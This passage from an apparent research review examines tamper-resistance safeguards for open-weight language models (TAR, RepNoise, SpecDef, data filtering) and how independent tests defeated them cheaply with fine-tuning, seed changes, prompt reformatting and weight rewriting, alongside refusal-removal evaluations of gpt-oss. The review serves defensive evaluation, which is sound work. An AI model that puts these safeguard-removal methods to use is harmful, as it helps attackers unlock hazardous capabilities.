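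Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The undefended model answered 70.5% of hazardous biology questions correctly. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and an average of 35.2% after them. Guessing would score 25%. No other method they tested averaged below 61% after the attacks. But TAR lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points across its biology, chemistry and cybersecurity versions. A version that protected refusals did less well, with harmful requests succeeding 63.9% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

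### Repeating the developers' tests

Qi, Wei and colleagues repeated the developers' tests, with small changes, on the released RepNoise and TAR models. They used only fine-tuning, to stay within each method's stated threat model.

| What they changed | Safeguard | Developers' result | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed | RepNoise | Low harmfulness | Worst of five runs almost as harmful as the undefended model, in two of three set-ups |
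| Random seed | TAR | Two attacks failed; a third reached about 45% on hazardous biology | Worst of five runs above 60% for all three attacks |
| Training software | RepNoise | Low harmfulness | As harmful as the undefended model, and more consistently so |
| Prompt format | TAR, first version | About 25% on hazardous biology, before any attack | Above 45%, still before any attack |

The original RepNoise tests had no randomness because the software always presented the data in the same order. A single run can easily mislead. An attack that works one time in five will usually fail in a single test, but an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of at least one success. The developers' figures were within the range that Qi, Wei and colleagues found, so nothing suggests that the developers misreported them.

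Without attacking the model, the researchers put the questions in Llama 3's usual chat format and graded the whole answer, whereas the standard test uses only the probabilities of the letters A to D. The first TAR model evidently still had much of the knowledge it seemed to have lost.

In further experiments, fine-tuning the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples largely restored its harmful answers, and fine-tuning the TAR model on text from outside the restricted subject largely restored its score on hazardous biology. Neither dataset contained the missing information, so the models must have retained it. Qi, Wei and colleagues therefore advise against describing such methods as "unlearning". They suspect that TAR works partly by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which hinders some attacks but leaves the knowledge in place.

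They also criticise how the TAR team summarised its results. The first version of the TAR paper counted 28 adversaries, but 20 of them trained on the same data with different settings. The TAR team had reported that one common type of fine-tuning largely defeated the safeguard. That type accounted for only two of the 28 adversaries, so it barely affected the average. Such an average depends on how many versions of each attack the testers happen to include.

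They mainly advise developers to make narrower claims. Developers should state which modifications a safeguard is meant to withstand, test it with attacks designed specifically to defeat it, repeat each attack with different random seeds, and emphasise the worst result.

### The developers' replies

The TAR team found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the model's other abilities, and released a corrected model. Changing the prompt format no longer raised the corrected model's score. But the seed results in the table come from this model, so the correction didn't stop the fine-tuning attacks.

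As a side effect, the corrected model often replied with nonsense when Qi, Wei and colleagues asked it 100 harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the undefended Llama. The original tests had missed most of this damage because they measured general ability mainly with a multiple-choice exam, on which the score fell only from 65.7% to 55.0%.

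The TAR team also revised its claims. The paper's first version claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, while the revised version claims "hundreds of steps" and counts 26 adversaries. It acknowledges that resistance varies with the type of fine-tuning and is weaker in some settings that differ from those in the simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues expect later work to fix these weaknesses easily, because adding the relevant attacks to training could patch specific ones. But a developer can patch a model this way only before release, and attackers can take as long as they like to find an attack that A_train didn't include.

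### Can anyone prove that a safeguard will last?

RepNoise's lead author, Domenic Rosati, went on to study what such methods could ever guarantee. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, start from a standard result about how many steps training needs. For a smooth, bowl-shaped error surface and the best method that uses only slopes, the number is roughly

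k ≈ √(2 · L · d² / ε)

where L is the sharpest curvature of the surface, d is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is the error the attacker will accept. High curvature slows training because a long step would overshoot. A defender can therefore raise k by increasing L or d. Increasing d doesn't work well, because fine-tuned weights are usually close to the original ones. That leaves L, and the square root means that a defender has to increase it a hundredfold to make an attack ten times as long.

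The paper's own method, SpecDef, increases the curvature by making selected layers stretch their input up to a billion times as much in certain directions. It then adds layers that cancel the stretching, so the model's answers hardly change. Normal fine-tuning then breaks the model within a few steps. Applying SpecDef to a model with 20 billion parameters takes under 15 seconds.

The researchers then prove that an attacker can undo SpecDef. If M is the largest stretch in any layer, an attacker who makes the model k times as large can reduce M to its k-th root. (This k is unrelated to the number of steps above.) Doubling the model's size reduces a stretch of 1,000,000 to 1,000, and tripling it reduces the stretch to 100. The attacker has the advantage, because the defender has to multiply M to add a fixed amount to the model size the attacker needs. Under fairly standard assumptions, the proof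 covers any method that works by raising curvature this way. The researchers conclude that SpecDef may help against accidental misuse but offers only limited security against skilled attackers.

Other work on immunisation covers weaker attackers or makes weaker claims. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) analyses linear models and an attacker who trains only a simple final layer on top of fixed features, but someone who holds the weights can do much more. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests a method called BECON on language models and concludes that it "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". Stronger resistance also came with lower general performance.

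One might hope that removing the harmful information completely, as RepNoise tries to do, would give a guarantee. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that it doesn't. Their counterexample is a model with one weight, a. The input X is either +1 or −1, the right answer is X itself, and the model outputs a · X. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it outputs zero every time, so its output contains no information about the answer. The error on any example is

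½ · (a − 1)²

and its slope at a = 0 is −1. One training step of size 1 moves a from 0 to 1, and the model is then right every time.

The number of steps can also depend on the form of the weights. Many sets of weights compute exactly the same function, just as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 both make 12, but they respond differently to training. In one run on a very small language model, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues rewrote the weights in an equivalent form after an unlearning method had suppressed a task. The model's behaviour didn't change, but the number of steps needed to restore the task dropped from 280 to 25. If attackers can also rewrite the weights with little compute, a bound has to hold for the form they can reach that needs the fewest steps.

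These proofs don't show that every safeguard must fail. Removing information can still slow an attack, and a future method might not rely on curvature. But a guarantee would have to limit what training can achieve at every stage of an attack, and nobody has established such a limit for a large model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls mathematical security guarantees promising but notes that researchers have not yet demonstrated them at the scale of leading models.

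### The gap between developers' and independent tests

Papers on new safeguards often report resistance to fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues write that the best resistance independent testers have confirmed lasts only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and that methods which last longer tend to damage a model's knowledge and fluency.

Part of this gap may come from comparing examples with steps, since 300 steps of 32 examples each make 9,600 examples. For TAR, both figures are in steps, so the gap is real. The first version of the paper claimed that the safeguard withstood up to 5,000 steps, but Qi, Wei and colleagues broke it with no more than 1,000.

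Rosati, Zeng and colleagues found that even fewer steps were enough when they tested ten earlier methods, including RepNoise, on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They counted the steps an attacker needed to reach 60% on hazardous biology at five training speeds. At the four faster speeds, the undefended model took 10 to 30 steps, RepNoise 30 to 40, and TAR 66 to 126. At the slowest speed, RepNoise and TAR both stayed below 60% for the full 510 steps, but attackers can choose a faster speed.

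At matching speeds, TAR made the attack three to seven times as long, but the attack is very cheap. If each step cost 2.3 cents, as in the attack by O'Brien and colleagues, 126 steps would cost about $3.

Researchers proposing new methods have also found that older ones fail. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that harmful requests to a RepNoise model succeeded 74.5% of the time after fine-tuning, slightly more often than for a model with ordinary refusal training. Chen and colleagues then found that fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples raised a TAR model's rate of the most harmful answers from 3.3% to 56.7%. Some of these comparisons may be unfair, since researchers know their own method best and may apply other methods to models those methods weren't tuned for. Still, it is hard to name a method that has kept its reported resistance when someone else attacked it.

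The most likely explanation is that developers stop looking for attacks sooner. They improve a safeguard until it withstands the attacks they have thought of, then report how it does against those attacks. Research on fooling image classifiers went through the same cycle for a decade.

### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test every model and safeguard against the same attacks. They tested 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a published safeguard, including TAR. Of the nine attacks, two used ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, six used harmful data, and one altered the model's internal activity without changing its weights. For each pairing of model and attack, they ran 40 trials and reported the most harmful result within the 10% limit on lost exam score.

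Worst-case harmfulness exceeded 0.74 for every model, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Attackers didn't need an unusual technique, since plain harmful fine-tuning averaged 0.82 across the models, close to the 0.84 average of the attack that was usually the most damaging.

TAR was the only one of the five safeguards that noticeably lowered the worst case, from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on the exam before any attack, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended Llama. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. The 10% limit applied to each model's own starting score, so the attacked TAR model had to keep only nine-tenths of 0.18. Both attackers and other users would do better to start from the undefended Llama.

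A safeguard called CRL trains the model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless material apart. It gave some protection against accidental loss of safety, reducing average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. But it gave almost no protection against attackers, since average harmfulness after harmful fine-tuning was 0.85 with or without it.

The researchers also applied seven safeguards themselves to three models, using the settings that each method's inventors recommended:

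| Safeguard | Effect on harmfulness after malicious attacks | Cost in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune, SDD | Average within 0.04 of the undefended model, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B | Varied |
| TAR | Average fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct; no effect on the other two models | Varied |
| CTRL, T-Vaccine | Average still at least 0.70 on the Llama models | Llama exam scores fell from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09 |

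SDD is supposed to ruin a model's general ability when someone fine-tunes it for harm, but these attacks made the model harmful while preserving at least 90% of its exam score. Harmful fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily cause the self-destruction that Chen and colleagues saw in their own tests.

Size didn't protect models either. In a smaller set of tests, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 after harmful fine-tuning and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, both higher than their 8-billion-parameter counterparts after the same kind of attack. The researchers didn't test any safeguards on these larger models. They also tested only safeguards meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, not those meant to keep harmful knowledge out of it.

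### The same safeguard under a weak and a strong attack

Several of these methods were designed for less determined attackers, so Hossain and colleagues added a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and data that was only 2% harmful. If each step used eight examples, the model would see at most about ten harmful ones. They found the version of this attack that worked best against an undefended model and tuned Booster and a version of TAR to resist it. They then searched again for the most effective weak and strong attacks on the defended models.

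Booster trains a model to be less affected by simulated harmful updates. Under the weak attack, tuned Booster cut harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Tuned TAR cut harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the strong attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every combination of model and safeguard, whether or not the safeguard was tuned.

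The result on Qwen3-8B would support the claim that, with tuned Booster, the model's harmfulness stays below 0.1 if someone fine-tunes it for at most 64 steps on data that is at most 2% harmful. This could be useful to a company that trains on customer messages it hasn't fully checked, or to a provider that screens its customers' data and limits how long they can train. The result on Llama shows that the claim wouldn't carry over to another model without new tests.

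The same claim is true but almost useless against an attacker who holds the weights, because nobody enforces the limits of 64 steps and 2%. At 2.3 cents a step, 64 steps cost about $1.50 and 640 cost about $15, and an attacker who already has harmful data can use as much of it as they like. A budget for open weights has to be measured in something attackers can't easily get more of, such as money, specialised hardware or rare data.

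A safeguard that makes an attack several times as long could matter more for a model that is expensive to fine-tune. A sevenfold increase raises the cost of a $3 attack to $21 and of a $100,000 attack to $700,000. To claim this benefit for a very large model, a developer would need to test the safeguard at that size. The evidence for TAR and Booster comes from models with about 8 billion parameters.

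The claim must also specify which methods the attacker may use. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* both found that tampering that involves no training can defeat safeguards that developers have tested only against fine-tuning.

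## Is dangerous knowledge harder to restore if the model never learned it?

RepNoise, TAR and the other safeguards that testers have broken are all meant to hide dangerous material that a model has already learned, or to make it hard to use. Developers can instead keep the model from ever learning the material by removing it from the pretraining data, an approach called pretraining data filtering.

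Under Jain and colleagues' wrapper account, a suppressed ability is still in the model, which is why training on harmless or unrelated text could bring back much of what RepNoise and TAR had hidden. If the model never learned the material, the attacker has no suppressed ability to recover. They must find text containing the missing knowledge and train the model on it until it learns the material, which should take more data and computing power.

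The difference is one of degree. Filters miss some documents, and a model trained on ordinary biology already has much of the vocabulary and background that an attacker would otherwise have to teach it.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. They tried to exclude what they call biothreat proxy knowledge, which is published facts about viruses and laboratory techniques that stand in for more dangerous information.

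Their filter first checks each document for 6,178 scientific terms, which another language model extracted from papers on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stay in the training data without further checks. The rest go to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to tell proxy knowledge from ordinary biology and other text. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

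Checking documents against the list of terms takes little compute but is imprecise. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The researchers preferred false alarms to misses. For the "strong" filter, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the list flagged. For the "weak" filter, they used the classifier only in the final stage of pretraining, which covers 50 billion of the 550 billion tokens and contains more scientific text.

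| Model | Documents removed (main stage / final stage) | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, each answer scored separately | General exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 8.4% / 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 8.4% / 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. The filtered models did no better than that when they couldn't compare the answers side by side. On multiple choice, they still scored nine or ten points above chance, even though the researchers had removed the questions that models could guess from the options alone. The models probably retained some relevant knowledge or some skill at ruling out wrong answers.

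The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were less familiar with the exam format. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions, screened with the same list of terms. Both models' scores rose by about two points, so the gap between them remained.

### Resistance up to 10,000 steps

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues applied two versions of circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal activity on harmful text. One version also simulates attacks on that activity during training. They left out TAR, partly because applying it takes a lot of resources.

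Filtering the training data and circuit breaking worked about equally well before any tampering. But the filtered models resisted fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times what the circuit-breaking models withstood.

The researchers then ran the same attack with general text unrelated to biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. This is the best evidence in the paper that the filtered models lacked the knowledge.

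Filtering did worse than circuit breaking in one tampering test, in which an attack altered the models' internal activity without changing their weights. The attack considerably raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores, but not their scores when they judged each answer separately. The researchers suspect that it made the models better at multiple-choice questions in general. Combining filtering with circuit breaking helped against this attack, but added little or nothing against fine-tuning.

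The longest attack ended at 10,000 steps. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe that figure as the most training needed to recover the lost performance. They estimate that an attacker who already had the data could do it for less than $100. (The $234 given earlier is higher partly because they assume that the reported computing time covered four runs.)

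### Information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions, each answered in the abstract of a biology paper, and asked the models each question with and without the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, the filtered models did well, as did the unfiltered one. The models with circuit breaking mostly failed to use the abstract, because the method interferes with processing the subject even when the information is in the prompt.

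No defence, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the abstract. This is probably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the information that filtering had kept out.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can search for the right document could read it without a model's help. That is a fair reply when one paper states the fact plainly, but a weaker one when a novice needs ten papers explained, compared and applied to a problem, especially if the model can find the papers itself. Filtering therefore protects best against the spread of information that is hard to find, which an attacker would also have the most trouble assembling into training data.

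For a hosted model, the same limit can be useful. A provider could serve one filtered model to everyone and connect it to a database of sensitive research only for customers it trusts. If the weights are open, attackers can connect the model to whatever they like.

### Training on false information

If leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data makes a model harder to attack, adding false information might make it harder still. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude rewrite the biology papers in two ways. One version would look plausible to a non-expert but had the wrong names, numbers and technical terms. The other was close to nonsense, with constant references to school-level cell biology. The researchers mixed the rewritten papers into the data for the final stage of pretraining.

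The attempt to protect the models with false documents failed. The models seemed to learn slightly more slowly during fine-tuning attacks when the test was multiple choice, but on the other tests the false documents raised biology scores more often than they lowered them. Since false papers shouldn't teach true facts, the researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better. They had also altered each document separately, so the errors probably didn't form a consistent set of false beliefs. An earlier, smaller experiment at Anthropic changed a model's beliefs this way, so a more careful set of documents might still work.

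### A second attack on the same models

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, who proved that removing information can't by itself guarantee slow recovery, also attacked the released Deep Ignorance models. They fine-tuned each model for 293 steps on questions from the hazardous biology test and repeated each attack three times. In some runs they first rewrote the weights in an equivalent form, which takes very little computation and leaves the model's answers unchanged.

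| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Strong filter, rewritten to speed up the attack | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to slow down the attack | 61.5% | 42.7% |

With their original weights, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one, as O'Brien and colleagues would predict. Rewriting the filtered model's weights closed the gap on the training questions, and rewriting the unfiltered model's weights made it look about as resistant as the filtered one. The researchers conclude that filtering may do little or nothing for tamper resistance once testers account for the form of the weights.

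The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. On held-out questions, which are the better test of knowledge, the sped-up filtered model was six points behind the unfiltered one, although results varied by about five points between runs. An attacker might be able to speed up the unfiltered model too, so the fair comparison is between the fastest attack on each. The attack was also much shorter than 10,000 steps and used exam questions instead of research papers. Still, the experiment shows that part of the measured resistance could come from the form of the weights and not from missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' figure needs to be retested against an attacker who can change that form.

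### Filtering medicine and viral proteins

Researchers without the budget for large models have tested filtering on harmless subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters while preserving knowledge of biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them, since a news story or a cookery page can contain a sentence of medicine. Removing only the words and phrases reduced medical ability by the same amount while harming biology less.

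The effect grew with scale. The largest model with medical tokens removed predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With medical documents removed instead, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Resistance to fine-tuning was less impressive. Compared with a model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method, a token-filtered model needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens to regain medical performance, but a document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as many.

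Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them for an occasional step in the opposite direction, which made the model worse at predicting medical text. After pretraining, they counted how many tokens of medical papers it took to bring each model level with an unfiltered one:

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
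|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

At the largest size, the attack took 20 times as long with suppression as with filtering alone, and suppression did little harm to general ability. (The settings for the last row were slightly different.) But 2.09 million tokens is still very little training for a model this small. It is about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. One H100 would finish them in less than half a minute at the speed O'Brien and colleagues reached in pretraining.

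Document filtering looks far weaker here than in Deep Ignorance, where resistance lasted for hundreds of millions of tokens. Much of the difference probably comes from how the studies measured recovery. Rathi and Radford, like Glarou and Jaggi, measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, which can improve as the model picks up their style and vocabulary. In Deep Ignorance, O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts. The studies also used models of different sizes and covered different subjects, so neither figure is a safe estimate for another model.

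Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK's AI Security Institute, studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Biologists usually release such models with open weights, and some developers already leave viral data out of them. The team left viral proteins out of the training data for models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. This made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, and made the two largest worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed.

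Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost no more than about $80, even for the 3-billion-parameter model. Without any viral data, training on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of the largest model's original gap in predicting viral mutations. So the reassuring result with unrelated text in Deep Ignorance may not extend to text or data from a neighbouring subject. The necessary viral sequences were also public, which removes the obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow attackers. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data or to the models themselves.

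These studies had conflicting results on how model size affects recovery. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed a larger one. The largest model in any of these fine-tuning tests has 6.9 billion parameters, far too few to settle how well filtering would resist fine-tuning in a model the size of Kimi K3.

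### Anthropic and OpenAI

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers used a classifier to remove material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then pretrained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the margin above chance, which Anthropic reports as a 33% reduction. Scores on ordinary tasks didn't drop significantly.

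The margin was small to begin with, so the experiment reveals little about a model with a lot of dangerous knowledge. It also shows that filters are hard to judge in advance. A more powerful classifier did best on the labelled examples, but adding it as a second check left the model with slightly more harmful knowledge than no filtering did. The team left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

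OpenAI's result is less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compares the open-weight gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that does about as well on general tests. OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss. The researchers trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but the two performed about equally well.

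Several differences could explain why filtering seemed to work in Deep Ignorance and not here:

- Halving is much milder than removal. A fact that appears in 40 documents still appears in about 20 afterwards, and a large model may need only a few. OpenAI also filtered out hazardous material, but the comparison tests the halving, since that is the difference the researchers name.
- O'Brien and colleagues' models differed only in their data. OpenAI compared two products that may differ in many other ways, and some of those could have offset the missing biology.
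- The tests ask for different things. OpenAI's biology tests include finding errors in laboratory procedures and working out why an experiment failed. A model that reasons well may manage this with general biology, whereas a question about one specific finding depends more on having read it.

Wallace and colleagues conclude that the filtering brought no easy gains, and that attackers may not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology either. Casper and colleagues conclude from the two results that filtering can work, but that its success may depend heavily on how developers do it. They note that developers often don't publish how much data they removed, which makes such comparisons difficult.

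### Which harms can filtering cover?

Filtering training data suits precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents. A model is unlikely to work out the result of a particular virology experiment from unrelated documents. Even so, the filter may have to be broad. According to Casper and colleagues, removing an entire scientific or engineering field has produced durable safeguards, while removing a niche topic has not. A broad filter also removes knowledge that doctors and researchers have good uses for.

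Unlike dangerous knowledge, toxic language and willingness to help with harmful requests depend more on style than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small models from another group, one trained without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the other, and much easier to mislead with a prompt full of harmful examples. A model trained without insults has still learned all the words in them and how people address each other, so an attacker has to supply very little.

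Filtering doesn't teach a model to refuse, but developers can add refusal training afterwards. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to decline medical questions and answer others. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed learned this better than the unfiltered model. The model trained on data with medical documents removed learned it badly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Since an attacker can remove refusals, refusal training mainly helps with users who don't tamper with the model.

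Hacking is a harder case, and Casper and colleagues list it as an open question. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it, and that knowledge appears throughout ordinary programming text. A developer could remove from the training data exploit code and guides to breaking into networks, but a capable programmer can work out much of what they contain.

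Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to keep dangerous knowledge in some versions of a model and remove it from others. During pretraining, they steer what the model learns about a subject into a separate module that the developer can later delete. They tested modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module leaves a model similar to one trained on data filtered to exclude that subject. A single training run covers every combination of modules, so their five-version example cost a fifth as much as filtering. A developer could keep the cybersecurity module for vetted customers and publish the weights without it. Whether the deletion lasts would then depend on how much of the cybersecurity skill an attacker could rebuild from the ordinary programming knowledge left in the model.

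## Can a release be justified by assuming the safeguards will be removed?

A developer that can't rely on refusals, tamper-resistant training or filtered data can argue for a release without them. It assumes an attacker will remove the model's safeguards, so it removes them itself before release and measures what the resulting model can do. If even that model gives little help with serious harm, it hardly matters how easily someone can remove the refusals. In Google DeepMind's terms, this argument is an inability case rather than a control case.

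Assuming the safeguards will be removed is realistic for any popular open-weight model. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says 7,000 models have had their safeguards deliberately removed.

A developer that assumes its safeguards will be removed still has to consider an attack budget. It doesn't have to show how much training the safeguards survive, but it does have to train the model as hard as a real attacker would. If its staff use poor data or stop too early, they will underestimate what the model can do, and their case for release won't hold against an attacker who trains it better.

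### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues published the best-known test of this kind on August 5, 2025, and OpenAI used it in deciding to release gpt-oss. They assumed an attacker who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch but had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect data on a dangerous subject, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. That budget is more than 4,000 times the rental cost of the attack on the *Deep Ignorance* models.

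The researchers further trained gpt-oss-120b in two ways, using OpenAI's most effective methods. One brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and left its general ability largely intact. The other was meant to make it as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

One biology test consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Human experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it always refused, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts. A developer who tested only the released version would have missed this capability.

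For comparison, the researchers tested three open-weight models and a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse:

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
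| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Worse | Clearly better than all three |

The comparison with o3 supports a claim about absolute risk. OpenAI's risk framework has a "High" threshold for biology, which a model reaches when it gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below that threshold, so a model weaker than o3 should be below it too. It had already treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. However, the argument depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly. The margin was also thin, since the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average on four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio.

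Training the model to hack made little difference. The tests included competition puzzles, in which players break into a system to find hidden text, and five simulated networks that take a sequence of steps to compromise. On professional-level puzzles, the retrained model scored slightly higher than the original, but by less than the margin of error. No model, including o3, compromised any of the networks without hints.

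Wallace and colleagues say this is partly because the original model never refused the hacking tasks, so there was no refusal to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or abandoning a promising approach. The researchers estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

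The researchers list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did, which would make the true worst case higher than the one they measured. Their training data was fairly small and didn't cover every relevant skill, their tools were simple, and an attacker might gain something by training the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

### The untrained rivals

The researchers lacked the capacity to retrain every rival open model, so they compared the retrained gpt-oss with rivals that had not been retrained. An attacker could also retrain Kimi K2, so gpt-oss's lead probably overstates how much the release added, which makes the comparison conservative for OpenAI's claim. On the SecureBio tests, that lead was about three to five points over DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

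The researchers also compared the models as released, without browsing, and found that on most biology tests another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. This comparison could mislead in either direction, because models with equal scores may respond differently to retraining. The researchers acknowledge that ease of fine-tuning could matter to an attacker in ways that test scores don't capture.

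OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already available, without advancing the frontier. The evidence supports that conclusion for August 2025. OpenAI was assessing its own product, although SecureBio's tests were consistent with its conclusion.

### Open models since August 2025

Open models have improved a great deal since then, including at the general skills that held gpt-oss back in hacking. In July 2026, Kimi K3 got about halfway through a simulated network attack set by UK and US testers. The test was different from OpenAI's, but the result is far better than gpt-oss's zeros.

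More general tests show the same trend. In Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Inkling 2 Small scores 31 on an index of general ability, level with Google's closed Gemini 3.8 Flash and up from 13 for its own predecessor, which came out about three months earlier. In Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), Kimi K3 solves an average of about 56 of 69 problems that involve writing fast code for graphics processors, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Neither test measures help with weapons.

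The best models may also be approaching the ceiling on some biology tests. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the best open and closed models of August 2025 were already within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance on the test of unwritten practical knowledge. When several models score near the top, small differences in their scores are weak evidence of which would help an attacker more.

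These changes affect OpenAI's two arguments differently. The marginal risk of gpt-oss has probably fallen, because attackers now have better models to choose from. But its absolute risk may have risen, because the tools, data and methods for getting more out of the same weights keep improving. Anyone with the hardware can test whether it has risen, because the weights are public.

A developer can't reuse the 2025 result for a new model. Open models are much more capable now than when OpenAI released gpt-oss, so a new model could be much more capable than gpt-oss and still be "no more dangerous than existing open models." Wallace and colleagues expected this and warned that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at a similar pace.

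### Thinking Machines' test of Inkling

Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on July 15, 2026, and those of the smaller Inkling-Small on July 30. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published the next day, explains the decisions. Neither model was at the frontier, so the company mainly considered whether releasing them would add material risk beyond what existing open models already posed.

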